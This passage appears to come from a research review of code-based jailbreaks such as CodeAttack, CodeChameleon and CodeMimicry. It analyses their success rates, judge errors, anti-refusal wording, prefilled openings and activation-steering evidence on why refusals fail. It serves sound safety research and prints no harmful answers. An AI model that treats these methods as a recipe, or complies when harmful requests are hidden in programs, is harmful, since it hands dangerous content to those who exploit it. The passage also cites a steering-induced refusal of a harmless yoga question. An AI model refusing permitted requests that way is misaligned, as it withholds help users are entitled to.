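The five averages fall in the same order on both question sets, but the order doesn't hold for every model. On Llama-3.1-70B, CodeAttack did better than CodeChameleon. On GPT-5-chat, EquaCode succeeded on 84 percent of the AdvBench questions but only 6 percent of the HarmBench ones. This gap is hard to explain, but it is too large to be chance, so the questions or the test conditions must have differed in a way that affected the results.

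### Tries, judges and sample size

CodeMimicry's 96 percent success rate allows up to five tries per question. It succeeded on 75.5 percent of questions on the first try, lower than CodeChameleon's average of 85 percent. The second try raised the total to 88.2 percent, and the other three raised it to 96 percent. CodeMimicry's lead on AdvBench therefore comes from revising failed programs, which a fixed template can't do.

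Repetition helps simpler attacks too. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a variant of CodeAttack succeeded on about half of single tries against Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Within 100 tries, it succeeded on 95 to 97 percent of HarmBench questions.

Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, point out this weakness in their own automated prompt-search attack. The judge that guides their search also produces the reported success rate, and the search stops as soon as the judge accepts an answer. CodeMimicry works in much the same way. If a judge wrongly accepted 5 percent of harmless answers, independently each time, a series of five harmless answers would have a 23 percent chance of counting as a success.

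One comparison suggests that the judge's real error rate was much lower, at least for plain refusals. Liang and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting a prompt in ordinary language. They used the same judge and allowed five tries per question. PAIR never succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4, so the judge made no false acceptances in 250 answers. But partly harmless programs are harder to judge than refusals, and CodeMimicry probably produced more such programs than PAIR did.

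GPT-5-chat was both the judge and one of the eight targets. It might grade its own answers more leniently or more strictly than those of other models, so its figures need more caution than the rest. Only a score of 10 out of 10 counted as a success. This lowers every rate, and it may reduce the rate more for an attack that draws out short answers than for one whose program calls for detail.

Liang's group tested several judges against the labels that four specialists in language-model security gave to 300 pairs of prompts and responses. GPT-5-chat matched their labels 90 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o did about as well. Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, matched them 77 percent of the time. A search for stock refusal phrases matched them 56 percent of the time, little better than chance. Its list includes common words such as "never" and "cannot", which can easily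 appear in an answer that complies.

The 300 pairs came from an existing dataset, not from CodeMimicry's own output, so the 90 percent figure may not hold for answers written as programs. GPT-4 judged such answers more leniently in the CodeAttack study.

Liang and colleagues also ran the programs from successful attacks, and 97 percent worked without errors. This shows that the models wrote valid Python, but it is weak evidence that the content was accurate, because a program that only stores and prints sentences will run whether or not they are true.

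The small question sets add uncertainty of their own. CodeAttack succeeded on 18 of 50 questions against GPT-4o, or 36 percent. A standard way to calculate a 95 percent range for such a figure is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. With p̂ = 0.36 and n = 50, the range is about 24 to 50 percent. CodeMimicry's 45 out of 50 on the same model gives about 79 to 96 percent, so the difference between the two attacks is far too large to be chance. The difference between CodeAttack's rates on GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, 36 and 44 percent, could easily be. So could the difference between 94 and 96 percent on GPT-5-chat, which is a single question. The interval covers only the luck of which questions were in the set, and a biased judge would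 shift the whole range.

### A repaired gap or one familiar template

Most of the table suggests that CodeAttack's average of 28 percent reflects newer models' resistance to its particular template, rather than a broad repair of the weakness by developers since 2024. GPT-5-chat, for example, gave harmful answers to 6 percent of the questions in CodeAttack's format and 94 percent in CodeChameleon's.

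Developers may have trained their models on CodeAttack's published prompts, but there is no direct evidence of this. CodeChameleon still worked even though it is about as old and as public, and its template is just as fixed, so being well known is evidently not enough to stop a template from working.

The designs also differ in ways unrelated to age. CodeChameleon and CodeMimicry both include wording that discourages refusals, and CodeMimicry's success rate on GPT-4o falls by more than half without it. Part of their lead over CodeAttack may therefore come from that wording rather than from better use of code. CodeAttack's success also depends heavily on the encoding, but the comparison gives only one CodeAttack rate per model.

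The results on Claude Sonnet 4 are the best evidence for a broader improvement. All five designs did worse on it than on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On AdvBench, CodeChameleon fell from 100 to 70 percent and EquaCode from 84 to 24. CodeMimicry fell only from 100 to 90 percent, but its average number of tries per question rose from 1.10 to 2.54, and on HarmBench its rate dropped to 74 percent. A model that had only learned to recognize CodeAttack would not show this pattern. However, an attacker with five tries still got harmful answers to most of the questions.

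### Tests by other researchers

In a larger test, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, ran CodeAttack and dozens of other attacks on 20 models from 2025, using short HarmBench questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. CodeAttack's average success rate across the models works out to 59 percent, about twice the figure from Liang's group.

The average hides a wide split between models. CodeAttack succeeded less than 30 percent of the time on six of them:

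| Model | CodeAttack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.5 |

It succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on eleven others, including DeepSeek-V3.2 (83.5 percent), Llama-4-Scout (86.5 percent) and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 (92.5 percent). The two studies used different questions, judges and models, so their averages aren't directly comparable. But much of the difference probably comes from the choice of models, since Liang's group tested none of the Chinese models on which Wang's group found the highest rates.

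Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed templates are losing their effect, while attacks that adapt to the model's answers are not. This describes the six models in the table fairly well but fits the other fourteen poorly, because CodeAttack, a fixed template, still worked on most of them. ReNeLLM, which adapts its prompts, had an average success rate of only 31 percent across all 20 models.

Attacks succeeded less often on Claude Haiku 4.5 than on any other model in the study, averaging 13.4 percent across all attacks. The model was still relatively vulnerable to attacks that use code. CodeAttack succeeded 29.5 percent of the time, more than double the average, while several other well-known single-prompt attacks, including FlipAttack and DeepInception, never succeeded.

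There is less evidence on models released in 2026. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, agreed. The strongest type of attack, an automated search through many rewritten prompts, succeeded on 8.5 percent of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0 percent against Fable 5 and 8.8 percent against Fable 5.1.

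These rates are far below those in the earlier studies, partly because the judging was stricter. They also come from a search over rewritten prompts rather than from code completion, and one method's success rate can't be used to estimate the other's. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the same type of search succeeded on 8 percent of the questions, while CodeAttack succeeded on 29.5 percent.

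## Why completing a program weakens refusals

Researchers have offered three main explanations for these results. Ren and colleagues proposed two. The first is that a program looks so unlike the conversations in safety training that the training doesn't carry over. The second is that a model picks up a habit of finishing programs from code, and this habit can outweigh its training to refuse. Lv and colleagues suggested that a model refuses only if it notices a harmful intent before it starts to answer, and that a program can hide the intent until the model has started answering.

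All three explanations could be true of the same model, and all three predict that a question inside a program gets more harmful answers than a plain one. They differ in what should change the rate of harmful answers. If distance matters, unfamiliar inputs should raise the rate whether or not they leave anything to finish. If a pull towards completion matters, an obvious gap should raise it even when the question is easy to read. If early recognition matters, the rate should depend on when the model detects what the user wants.

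### Distance from the safety-training data

The distance explanation applies the idea of mismatched generalization to code. CodeAttack's average rates fit it better than the rates for individual models do. The string results also fit it awkwardly, because GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and CodeLlama-70b already gave harmful answers to most questions stored as whole sentences, so a less familiar encoding could add few more.

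A defender of the distance explanation can reply that a sentence inside a program is already far from a chat message, however readable it is. That may well be right, but it would make readability a poor guide to distance, and Ren's group had no other measure. Without another measure, researchers can too easily call an encoding distant just because it worked.

The best support comes from *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a study that did not involve code. The researchers rewrote each of 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms. In the conditional form, for example, "Explain how to bake bread" might become "If someone wanted to bake bread, how would they do it?" They gave the rewritten requests to 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted an attack as successful if any of ten tries worked. The conditional form was the most effective on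 every model. It raised the success rate over the original commands by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B).

Klerings and colleagues then found that commands heavily outnumbered other grammatical forms in three public datasets used to train models after pretraining. When they trained a model on more varied grammar, the worst-case attack success rate fell from 85 to 8 percent, with no loss of general ability. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of encodings, because the researchers changed the coverage of the training data and the weakness mostly went away. The other two explanations don't easily account for this result, because a conditional sentence leaves no program to finish and doesn't hide what the user wants.

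It is less clear how far the result applies to CodeAttack. Most AdvBench questions are phrased as commands, and the string encoding preserves that form, which these models refuse most reliably. Something about the surrounding code must also weaken refusals.

Some evidence suggests that the text around a request affects whether a model refuses it. Chat models receive each message inside a template, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, removed those closing markers and asked AdvBench questions in plain English. The refusal rate fell from 100 to 85.3 percent on Llama-2-7b, from 98 to 81.3 percent on a Qwen2 model, and from 96 to 58.9 percent on a Llama 3 model. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is a crude method but is unlikely to explain the 37-point drop on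 the Llama 3 model. Refusals seem to depend partly on the usual format of a conversation, and a question stored in a program departs from that format more than one that is only missing its closing markers.

### A learned pull towards finishing code

Ren's group tested the model's tendency to complete programs by putting a harmless program before the prompt. They chose quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list, which will appear many times in a model's pretraining data. They reasoned that familiar code would make the prompt more like what the model learned to complete, and so strengthen the tendency.

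The test used the 50 distinct AdvBench questions, stored as a queue. Putting a quicksort program first raised CodeAttack's success rate from 32 to 42 percent on GPT-4-1106 and from 36 to 54 percent on Claude-2. Plain requests got no harmful answers from either model, with or without the sorting program, so the harmless code was not enough by itself.

The net gains are small, at five questions on GPT-4-1106 and nine on Claude-2. As a rough check, a sign test treats each change as a coin toss. All five questions would then change in the same direction 1 time in 16, and all nine 1 time in 256. This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that no question changed from a harmful answer to a harmless one, which can't be checked from the published rates. The Claude-2 result is probably real, but the GPT-4-1106 result could be luck.

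Even a solid rise in attack success wouldn't show whether the cause is the model's tendency to complete programs or the prompt's difference from ordinary conversation. Adding quicksort puts more code in the prompt and makes it less like a conversation, so both explanations predict weaker refusals. Quicksort is also an odd test of completion, because the sorting program is already finished and leaves the model nothing to complete.

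The results for plain requests fit the completion explanation but do not rule out distance. If distance weakens refusals, putting a block of code before a plain request should raise the success rate at least slightly, whereas the completion explanation predicts no change, because there is still nothing to finish. The rate stayed at zero. But if both models were very far from answering the plain questions, the quicksort code could have moved them closer without producing a single harmful answer.

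The rise might also have come from the sorting program diluting the harmful question. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving weaken the internal signal that goes with refusal, and a sorting program might do the same. Ren and colleagues don't report results for harmless prose of the same length, which would have tested for dilution, or for an unfinished sorting program, which would have been a better test of completion.

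When a comment replaced CodeAttack's function, GPT-4 and Claude-2 often swapped the harmful question for a harmless one and completed the program anyway. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar behaviour in newer models, some of which recognized the sensitive part of a task and filled it with innocent content instead of refusing. A model that hadn't noticed the harm would have had no reason to make the swap, so these models apparently noticed it and still finished the task. This would be expected if models tend to complete programs even when they recognize harm in them.

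This explains why the refusal is missing, but not why the content is harmful in other cases, since a list of healthy eating habits completes the program just as well.

CodeAttack's encodings also show that leaving a gap in the code isn't enough on some models. Every version ends with the same empty list, but on GPT-4-1106 the success rate was 69 points higher with stacks than with strings. The stack version leaves a little more code to write, but hardly enough to explain the difference. Lv's group found much the same on the Llama-2 models, where unscrambled questions rarely worked even though the program had the same parts to fill in.

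### Recognizing intent before the reply begins

Lv and colleagues ran two tests of their early-recognition idea on the Llama-2 chat models.

In one test, the researchers checked whether the models could recover the scrambled questions. CodeChameleon's prompt tells the model to write out the recovered question before answering it, so the researchers could compare it with the original. The table gives the percentage of questions whose meaning the model recovered, according to GPT-4, followed by the attack success rate for the same scrambling method.

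| Scrambling method | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-13b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed word order | 89 / 70.7 | 87 / 63.5 | 90 / 46.2 |
| Sorted by word length | 94 / 75.5 | 94 / 70.0 | 97 / 61.0 |
| Odd and even positions | 96 / 73.5 | 93 / 85.5 | 91 / 71.0 |
| Tree structure | 88 / 86.5 | 86 / 76.0 | 88 / 74.5 |

The models rarely reproduced the hidden questions word for word, and in three of the twelve cases they never did. But they nearly always recovered the meaning, and often went on to answer. With the tree structure, the smallest model recovered 88 percent of the questions and gave harmful answers to 86.5 percent. Writing out a readable version of a question it would normally refuse rarely stopped it from answering. This fits the idea that a model has to recognize a harmful question early for that recognition to lead to a refusal.

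The largest model's results fit this explanation less well. With reversed word order, it recovered 90 percent of the questions but gave harmful answers to only 46.2 percent. If both figures come from the same questions, it worked out the meaning of at least 43.8 percent of them and still gave no harmful answer. So recognition can affect the answer even when it comes after the reply has begun. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, sometimes refused a harmful task at once and sometimes only after several steps. Long inputs increased the share of late refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

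In the other test, Lv's group began the reply to each unscrambled question with an agreeable opening, and the models gave harmful answers 92 percent of the time on average. The researchers took this as support for their idea.

The whole question was in the model's input, in plain English, before the reply began, so the model could have recognized the intent. The forced opening took up the start of the reply, where a refusal would usually go.

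Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so this weakness does not depend on code. Llama-2-7b began its answers to 96.1 percent of 330 plainly worded harmful instructions with one of two stock refusals or apologies. When the researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer for the model, the attack's success rate rose from near zero to over 50 percent as the opening got longer.

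They also tried the reverse on the base version of Llama-2-7b, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time, but only 2.1 percent when its reply began with a short apology and refusal. The model had already learned in pretraining how replies with that kind of opening continue.

Code completion may weaken refusals by changing how a reply begins. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that refusals usually start within the first 20 tokens of output. A reply that completes a program probably uses those tokens for an import or the first line of a function, where an apology would be out of place. By the time the model reaches the answer list, it is well past the point where it normally refuses. This would also help explain the high rates for stacks on GPT-4 and Claude-2, because a stack needs more code before the answer. None of these studies tested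 the idea directly on CodeAttack. It also combines elements of all three explanations, since the unusual opening matters only because safety training concentrates on the usual one.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that trigger words made little difference to whether two models refused harmful questions. A Qwen model refused all the AdvBench questions tested, with or without typical trigger words, and a second model refused 66 percent of those with the words and 59 percent of those without. The words had much more influence on harmless requests, where the Qwen model refused 59 percent of those that sounded alarming and 8 percent of the others. Scrambling is therefore unlikely to work by breaking up alarming phrases. If the models respond mainly to meaning, scrambling has to interfere with how they work out the meaning, or delay it.

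Ren and colleagues provide some evidence that code makes harm harder to recognize. They asked seven models to judge their own answers to CodeAttack, first as complete programs and then as text extracted from them. GPT-3.5 rated 40 percent of its programs harmful but 84 percent of the extracted texts. For Claude-1 the figures were 26 and 58 percent, and for Llama-2-70b 12 and 40 percent. Sometimes the models missed the harmful content, and sometimes they saw that it could be harmful but argued that a program didn't really give the user what the question asked for.

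CodeLlama-70b was the exception. It rated 98 percent of the programs harmful, apparently because they contained sensitive words, and often refused to judge the extracted text.

The comparison is good because it changes the format and keeps the content. But it concerns finished answers, and a model might find harmful questions in a program easier or harder to recognize than harmful answers. The result also fits the distance explanation, since the ability to judge harm may itself carry over poorly to code. In that case, the two explanations would describe the same failure, in which distance makes the model worse at recognizing harm.

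Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower a model's internal signal for refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, which is a further problem for any explanation based on recognition. They tested persuasion, optimized strings and role-playing templates, but not code. If code-embedded requests work the same way, the model recognizes the harmful intent in time but still fails to refuse.

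### How much of the effect comes from code

All three explanations depend on the assumption that the program is the main reason refusals weaken. CodeMimicry pairs each program with a separate request in English, which makes it possible to test this assumption. Liang and colleagues varied that request while attacking GPT-4o with 50 AdvBench questions.

| Request sent with the program | Success rate (%) |
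|---|---|
| Full wording | 90 |
| Same content in different words | 72 |
| Full wording without the ban on refusals | 32 |
| One short sentence asking the model to complete the code | 40 |
| No request, only the program | 36 |

Removing the ban on refusals reduced the attack's successes from 45 to 16. Without the ban, the rest of the wording seems to add nothing, since the last three rates differ by only two to four questions. CodeAttack, which has no such ban, also succeeded on 36 percent of the questions against GPT-4o in the same study.

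So well over half of CodeMimicry's success on GPT-4o depends on an English instruction not to refuse. Such instructions need no code, and Wei and colleagues had already described them in 2023 as an example of competing objectives. The program looks even less special next to PAIR, an attack that persistently rewords questions in ordinary language. PAIR succeeded on 32 percent of the questions against GPT-4o, about as often as the unfinished program did without the instruction.

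Code may contribute more than a third of the effect. Liang's group didn't try the ban with plain questions, so it's unclear whether it would have worked without a program around it. The two may depend on each other. The experiment also used only GPT-4o, and PAIR did far worse on other models, scoring 4 percent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and zero on Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody has reported how CodeMimicry would do on those models without the ban.

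CodeChameleon's comparison of code and text instructions fills part of this gap, because both versions contained wording that discouraged refusals. The code version still worked better on every Llama-2 model. The wording wasn't identical, and the code version had a longer structure with separate places for a plan and a solution, but the result makes it hard to argue that the English wording accounts for the whole effect.

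Some of the English is inside the program, in comments and similar notes that usually describe what its empty parts should contain. In another test, Liang and colleagues removed these notes before the code reached GPT-4o. CodeMimicry's success rate fell from 90 to 20 percent, CodeChameleon's from 94 to 34 and CodeAttack's from 36 to 8. Without the notes, a model may be more likely to refuse, or it may just not know what to write. Either would lower the success rate, so the results don't show which one caused the drop.

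Other formats weaken refusals too. The equation in EquaCode did so without any code. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) cites several studies in which models refused less often when they had to choose from a list of answers. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) gave nine leading models harmless tasks involving harmful material. When the task was translation, just over half of the passages led to a harmful response. This is a milder failure, because the user supplies the harmful content and the model only reworks it. But in each case the model has a well-defined task that calls for a certain form of answer, and a refusal doesn't fit that form.

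Code may therefore be an especially effective example of a more general pattern. Programs have clear gaps, models are very good at filling them, and the contents can be as long and detailed as the user likes. A multiple-choice question also has a clear gap, but a single-letter answer conveys little information.

### Ability and refusal in one number

An attack on a model that can't follow the program will fail, and it will look the same in the results as a refusal. If a misread question never counts as a success, the attack success rate is the product of two probabilities:

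$$\mathrm{ASR} = P(\text{understood}) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{understood})$$

A model that understands 60 percent of the programs and gives harmful answers to 90 percent of those has a success rate of 54 percent. A model that understands 90 percent and gives harmful answers to 60 percent of those has the same success rate, even though its safeguards are much better.

This affects nearly every comparison in the field. A model that is bigger, newer or further trained on code will usually understand more of the programs, which raises the rate even if its safeguards haven't changed. Comparisons between encodings or programming languages are affected too, because some are harder to read than others. But greater ability may also lower the rate. GPT-4 and Claude-2 were better than GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 at spotting harm in their own programs, so a more capable model may also be more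 likely to recognize what it is doing.

Dividing the success rate by the recovery rate from Lv's test gives a rough correction. With reversed word order, the corrected rates are 79 percent for the smallest Llama-2 model and 51 percent for the largest. The gap remains after the correction, so the larger model's lower success rate probably comes from stronger resistance rather than trouble reading. With the tree structure, the corrected rates are 98 and 85 percent.

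Ren's group didn't measure recovery this way, so the stack results on Llama-2-7b have no similar correction. The correction would probably be large, since the weaker models often misread stacks.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would change one thing at a time and measure the model's understanding separately. Each harmful question would need a harmless twin, such as the one about baking bread, with about the same length and structure. The researchers would give the model both in the same format and count a harmful question only if the model handled its twin correctly. They would leave out any wording about refusals, or keep it the same throughout.

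Researchers could independently vary the format of a question and whether it leaves a gap to fill. A question can appear in prose with nothing to complete, in prose with a numbered list of blanks, in a finished program followed by a request for an answer, or in a program with an empty list. CodeAttack and its successors mainly compare plain prose with a program containing an empty list, which changes both the format and the gap at once.

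Early recognition needs a separate change. Before completing anything, the model could state in one sentence what the program's author wants to know. In a control condition it would state something irrelevant, such as which programming language the author used, because any extra exchange in ordinary language makes the prompt more like a conversation. The explanations predict different results:

| Change | Distance | Pull towards completion | Early recognition |
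|---|---|---|---|
| Prose becomes code, with no gap in either | Rate rises | No change | No change if the question stays readable |
| A gap appears, in the same format | No change | Rate rises | No change |
| The model first states what the author wants | No change beyond the control | No change beyond the control | Rate falls |

If leaving a gap to fill raised the rate of harmful answers as much in prose as in code, the cause would be a general tendency to complete things, and training on programs would explain little of the effect.

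The closest existing study is about agents. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated why Llama 3.1-8B refused 58 percent of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3 percent as an agent with tools. They suspected the tool descriptions, which agents normally receive in a structured format similar to code. To test this, they rewrote the descriptions as plain text with the same meaning and, separately, kept the structure but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones. They also tested a long chatbot prompt to see whether length explained the difference.

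The researchers measured how well a score computed from the model's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separation was 0.927 with the ordinary chatbot prompt and 0.916 with the long one, so length mattered little. Structured tool descriptions lowered it to 0.740. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text raised it to 0.885, but keeping the structure and filling it with invented words gave only 0.776. Most of the loss therefore came from the format rather than from what the descriptions said, and two other models showed the same pattern.

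Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tools teaches models to treat this format as a cue to act, which resembles the tendency to complete a program. Distance would explain the scores equally well, because their design has no condition that changes the distance while keeping the format the same, though one would be fairly simple to add.

The experiment would also need more questions than most of these studies use. Researchers would need about 360 questions in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise like the one on GPT-4-1106, from 32 to 42 percent. They would need somewhat fewer if they used the same questions in every condition. HarmBench has enough text questions for this.

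## What the model's internal activations show

The experiments described so far compare what models write. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These might differ between a model that missed a harmful question and one that recognized it and answered anyway. Because this work requires open models, the evidence comes mostly from Llama and Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters, and the findings may not apply to GPT or Claude.

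### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, usually several thousand long, called a hidden state or activation. The last token's hidden state matters most here because the model uses it to choose the first word of its reply. Geometrically, a hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so two states can be near each other or far apart, and the difference between them has a direction.

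Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this idea to 13 open chat models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless group from that of the harmful group. Doing this at different layers and token positions gave them many candidate directions, and they kept the one that best controlled refusals of other instructions. Removing this direction from a model's activations made it answer harmful requests that it had refused before, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could strain the body.

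Later studies mostly use the same calculation. For two sets of inputs A and B, with average hidden states μ_A and μ_B at some layer, the direction v and the score s of an input x are

$$v=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert},\qquad s(x)=h(x)\cdot v$$

where h(x) is the hidden state of x. Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The score, called the projection of x onto v, measures how far x lies in the direction of A.

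Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 4) for refused prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the refusal direction is (0.8, 0.6). The refused average scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and the harmless average scores 1.4. A new prompt at (2, 1) scores 2.2, much closer to the harmless average's score. A prompt at (−1, 5) also scores 2.2, even though it is far from the harmless average, because the score doesn't measure differences at right angles to the refusal direction.

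Refusal may not depend on a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work that found families of directions that can control it. A prompt that scores low on one direction could still score high on another.

### CodeMimicry prompts inside Llama 3

Liang and colleagues collected 50 CodeMimicry prompts that had worked on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 50 that the model had refused. For comparison, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 50 unfinished programs based on harmless requests. They recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer and plotted the results in two dimensions. The three groups overlapped in the earlier layers. From about layer 16, halfway through the model, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the successful ones still overlapped with the harmless programs.

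The researchers then calculated a refusal direction from the refused prompts and the harmless code. The refused prompts' scores kept rising in later layers, but the successful prompts' scores stayed close to those of the harmless code throughout. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, with the widest gap in its final layers, although that test had only 27 refused prompts. Liang's group concluded that the model could not distinguish the malicious intent of the successful prompts from harmless code.

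The method guarantees part of this result. Since the direction runs from the harmless average to the refused average, the refused prompts must score higher on average, by exactly the distance between the two. The experiment could still discover where the successful prompts would fall. The paper also treats positive scores as refusal and negative scores as compliance, but zero doesn't mark the boundary between them in this formula. In the example above, both averages are positive and the halfway point is 3.9.

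Even this result is less surprising than it looks, because Liang's group had sorted the prompts by outcome. The last hidden state has to lead to the first word of an apology when the model is about to refuse, and to the start of a program for both the successful prompts and the harmless code. Hidden states that lead to similar first words tend to be similar, especially in the final layers, regardless of what else they encode about the question. Zhao and colleagues raised this problem with earlier jailbreak studies, where successful prompts may have resembled harmless ones at the last token only because the model accepted both.

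*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* avoids some of this circularity in its study of multiple-choice questions. The researchers calculated the refusal direction from a separate set of prompts, then compared the same hazardous questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form, without selecting questions by their multiple-choice results. Each score is the cosine similarity between the model's hidden state and the refusal direction, so it ignores the hidden state's length and cannot exceed 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, questions the model usually refused in open-ended form scored 0.11 to 0.12 in that form but about 0.035 as multiple choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The effect was much weaker on Qwen3-8B.

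Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing an answer letter raised the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, though most of the suppression of refusals remained. A similar study of code could score each harmful question both in plain English and inside a program, and include every prompt whether or not the attack worked.

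### Steering the activations

A projection only measures the model's hidden states. In steering, researchers add a direction to those states while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. Liang and colleagues calculated a direction from the refused and successful CodeMimicry prompts and added it while the model processed the successful ones. The model then refused some of them, and refused more when the direction was added more strongly. The effect was strongest near layer 16, or near layer 40 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers also steered the smaller model on prompts it had refused, which led it to complete the programs with harmful content.

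The paper describes this direction as running from refusal towards success, but its formula subtracts the average for successful prompts from the average for refused ones, so adding the result should push the model towards refusal. The observed rise in refusals fits the formula. The test on refused prompts presumably used the opposite sign, though the paper doesn't mention changing it.

Steering is better evidence than the projections because it shows that these activations affect whether the model refuses. But it doesn't explain why the successful prompts failed to produce the refusal activations. It is also weak evidence of whether the model had recognized the harm, since the same kind of intervention made Gemma refuse a question about yoga.

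Another risk is that any large enough disturbance would change the model's behaviour. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *SpecCloak*, a study of requests for malicious software. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their chosen direction ended all 58 refusals. Of eight random directions of the same size, five ended no refusals, but the other three ended 1, 16 and 53. On Qwen3-8B, a random direction ended 42 of 63 refusals, largely by making the output degenerate into useless text.

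Liang's group reported no comparison with steering along random directions. Their finding that steering increased refusals is probably sound, because a random disturbance seems more likely to break a refusal than to produce one. Their opposite finding, that steering made the model write harmful programs for prompts it had refused, is harder to trust without that comparison.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

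Zhao and colleagues found that recognizing harm and refusing are at least partly separate inside a model, so a low refusal score does not by itself show that the model failed to recognize harm. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the closing markers after it. At the instruction's last token, the states grouped mainly by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model would answer lay near harmful requests that it would refuse. At the markers' last token, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. CodeMimicry's analysis used the last token of the whole input, so it probably measured refusal more than recognition of harm.

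To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, Zhao's group gave the model harmless requests and told it to answer "Certainly" if they could cause harm and "No" if they couldn't. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answers to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No", so it seemed to affect whether the model declines rather than its judgment of harm.

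A model can also still recognize a harmful request when it no longer refuses it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, forcing one small model to begin its replies agreeably cut its refusals from 100 to 3 percent. This could not change the model's representation of the prompt's harmfulness, which it had computed before the opening. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found a similar gap between recognition and refusal in diffusion language models, which refine a whole reply at once instead of writing it word by word. A classifier applied to the model's activations for the reply gave a median score of 0.998 to harmful requests that the model answered and 0.008 to harmless requests that it refused.

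Some of this recognition may predate safety training. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) identified a neuron (one number inside a layer) that controlled refusals in each of seven models. Suppressing it led the models to answer about 92 percent of harmful requests on average. In the base versions of four of these models, the same neuron already largely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. After safety training, it responded to harmful prompts at the closing markers. Kazemi and colleagues infer that safety training connects an existing signal to refusal. If so, hiding a harmful question in code could weaken refusals either by breaking that connection or by keeping the signal from appearing.

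*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing these possibilities. It calculates harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 AdvBench questions and 300 harmless chat prompts, then applies them to successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B. The jailbreaks were PAIR, CodeAttack and DAN, which gives the model a persona without restrictions. The paper also calculates separate directions for the reply.

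| Attack | Harmfulness score, prompt | Refusal score, prompt | Both scores, reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

At the prompt, CodeAttack scored much like harmless requests on both directions. If the scores are right, the model didn't represent the question as harmful while reading it, and did so only weakly while writing the answer. This fits better with the program hiding the intent than with the model detecting the harm and completing the program anyway. These prompts were selected for success, but that alone doesn't explain the low refusal score, because PAIR's successful prompts scored high for refusal.

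However, the comparison doesn't include harmless programs. Chua and colleagues calculated their directions from ordinary chat messages, so a program may score low on them just because it is code. The model could also represent harm in code along a different direction, which this test would miss. The moderate scores during the reply are hard to interpret for the same reason, since the answer was also in code.

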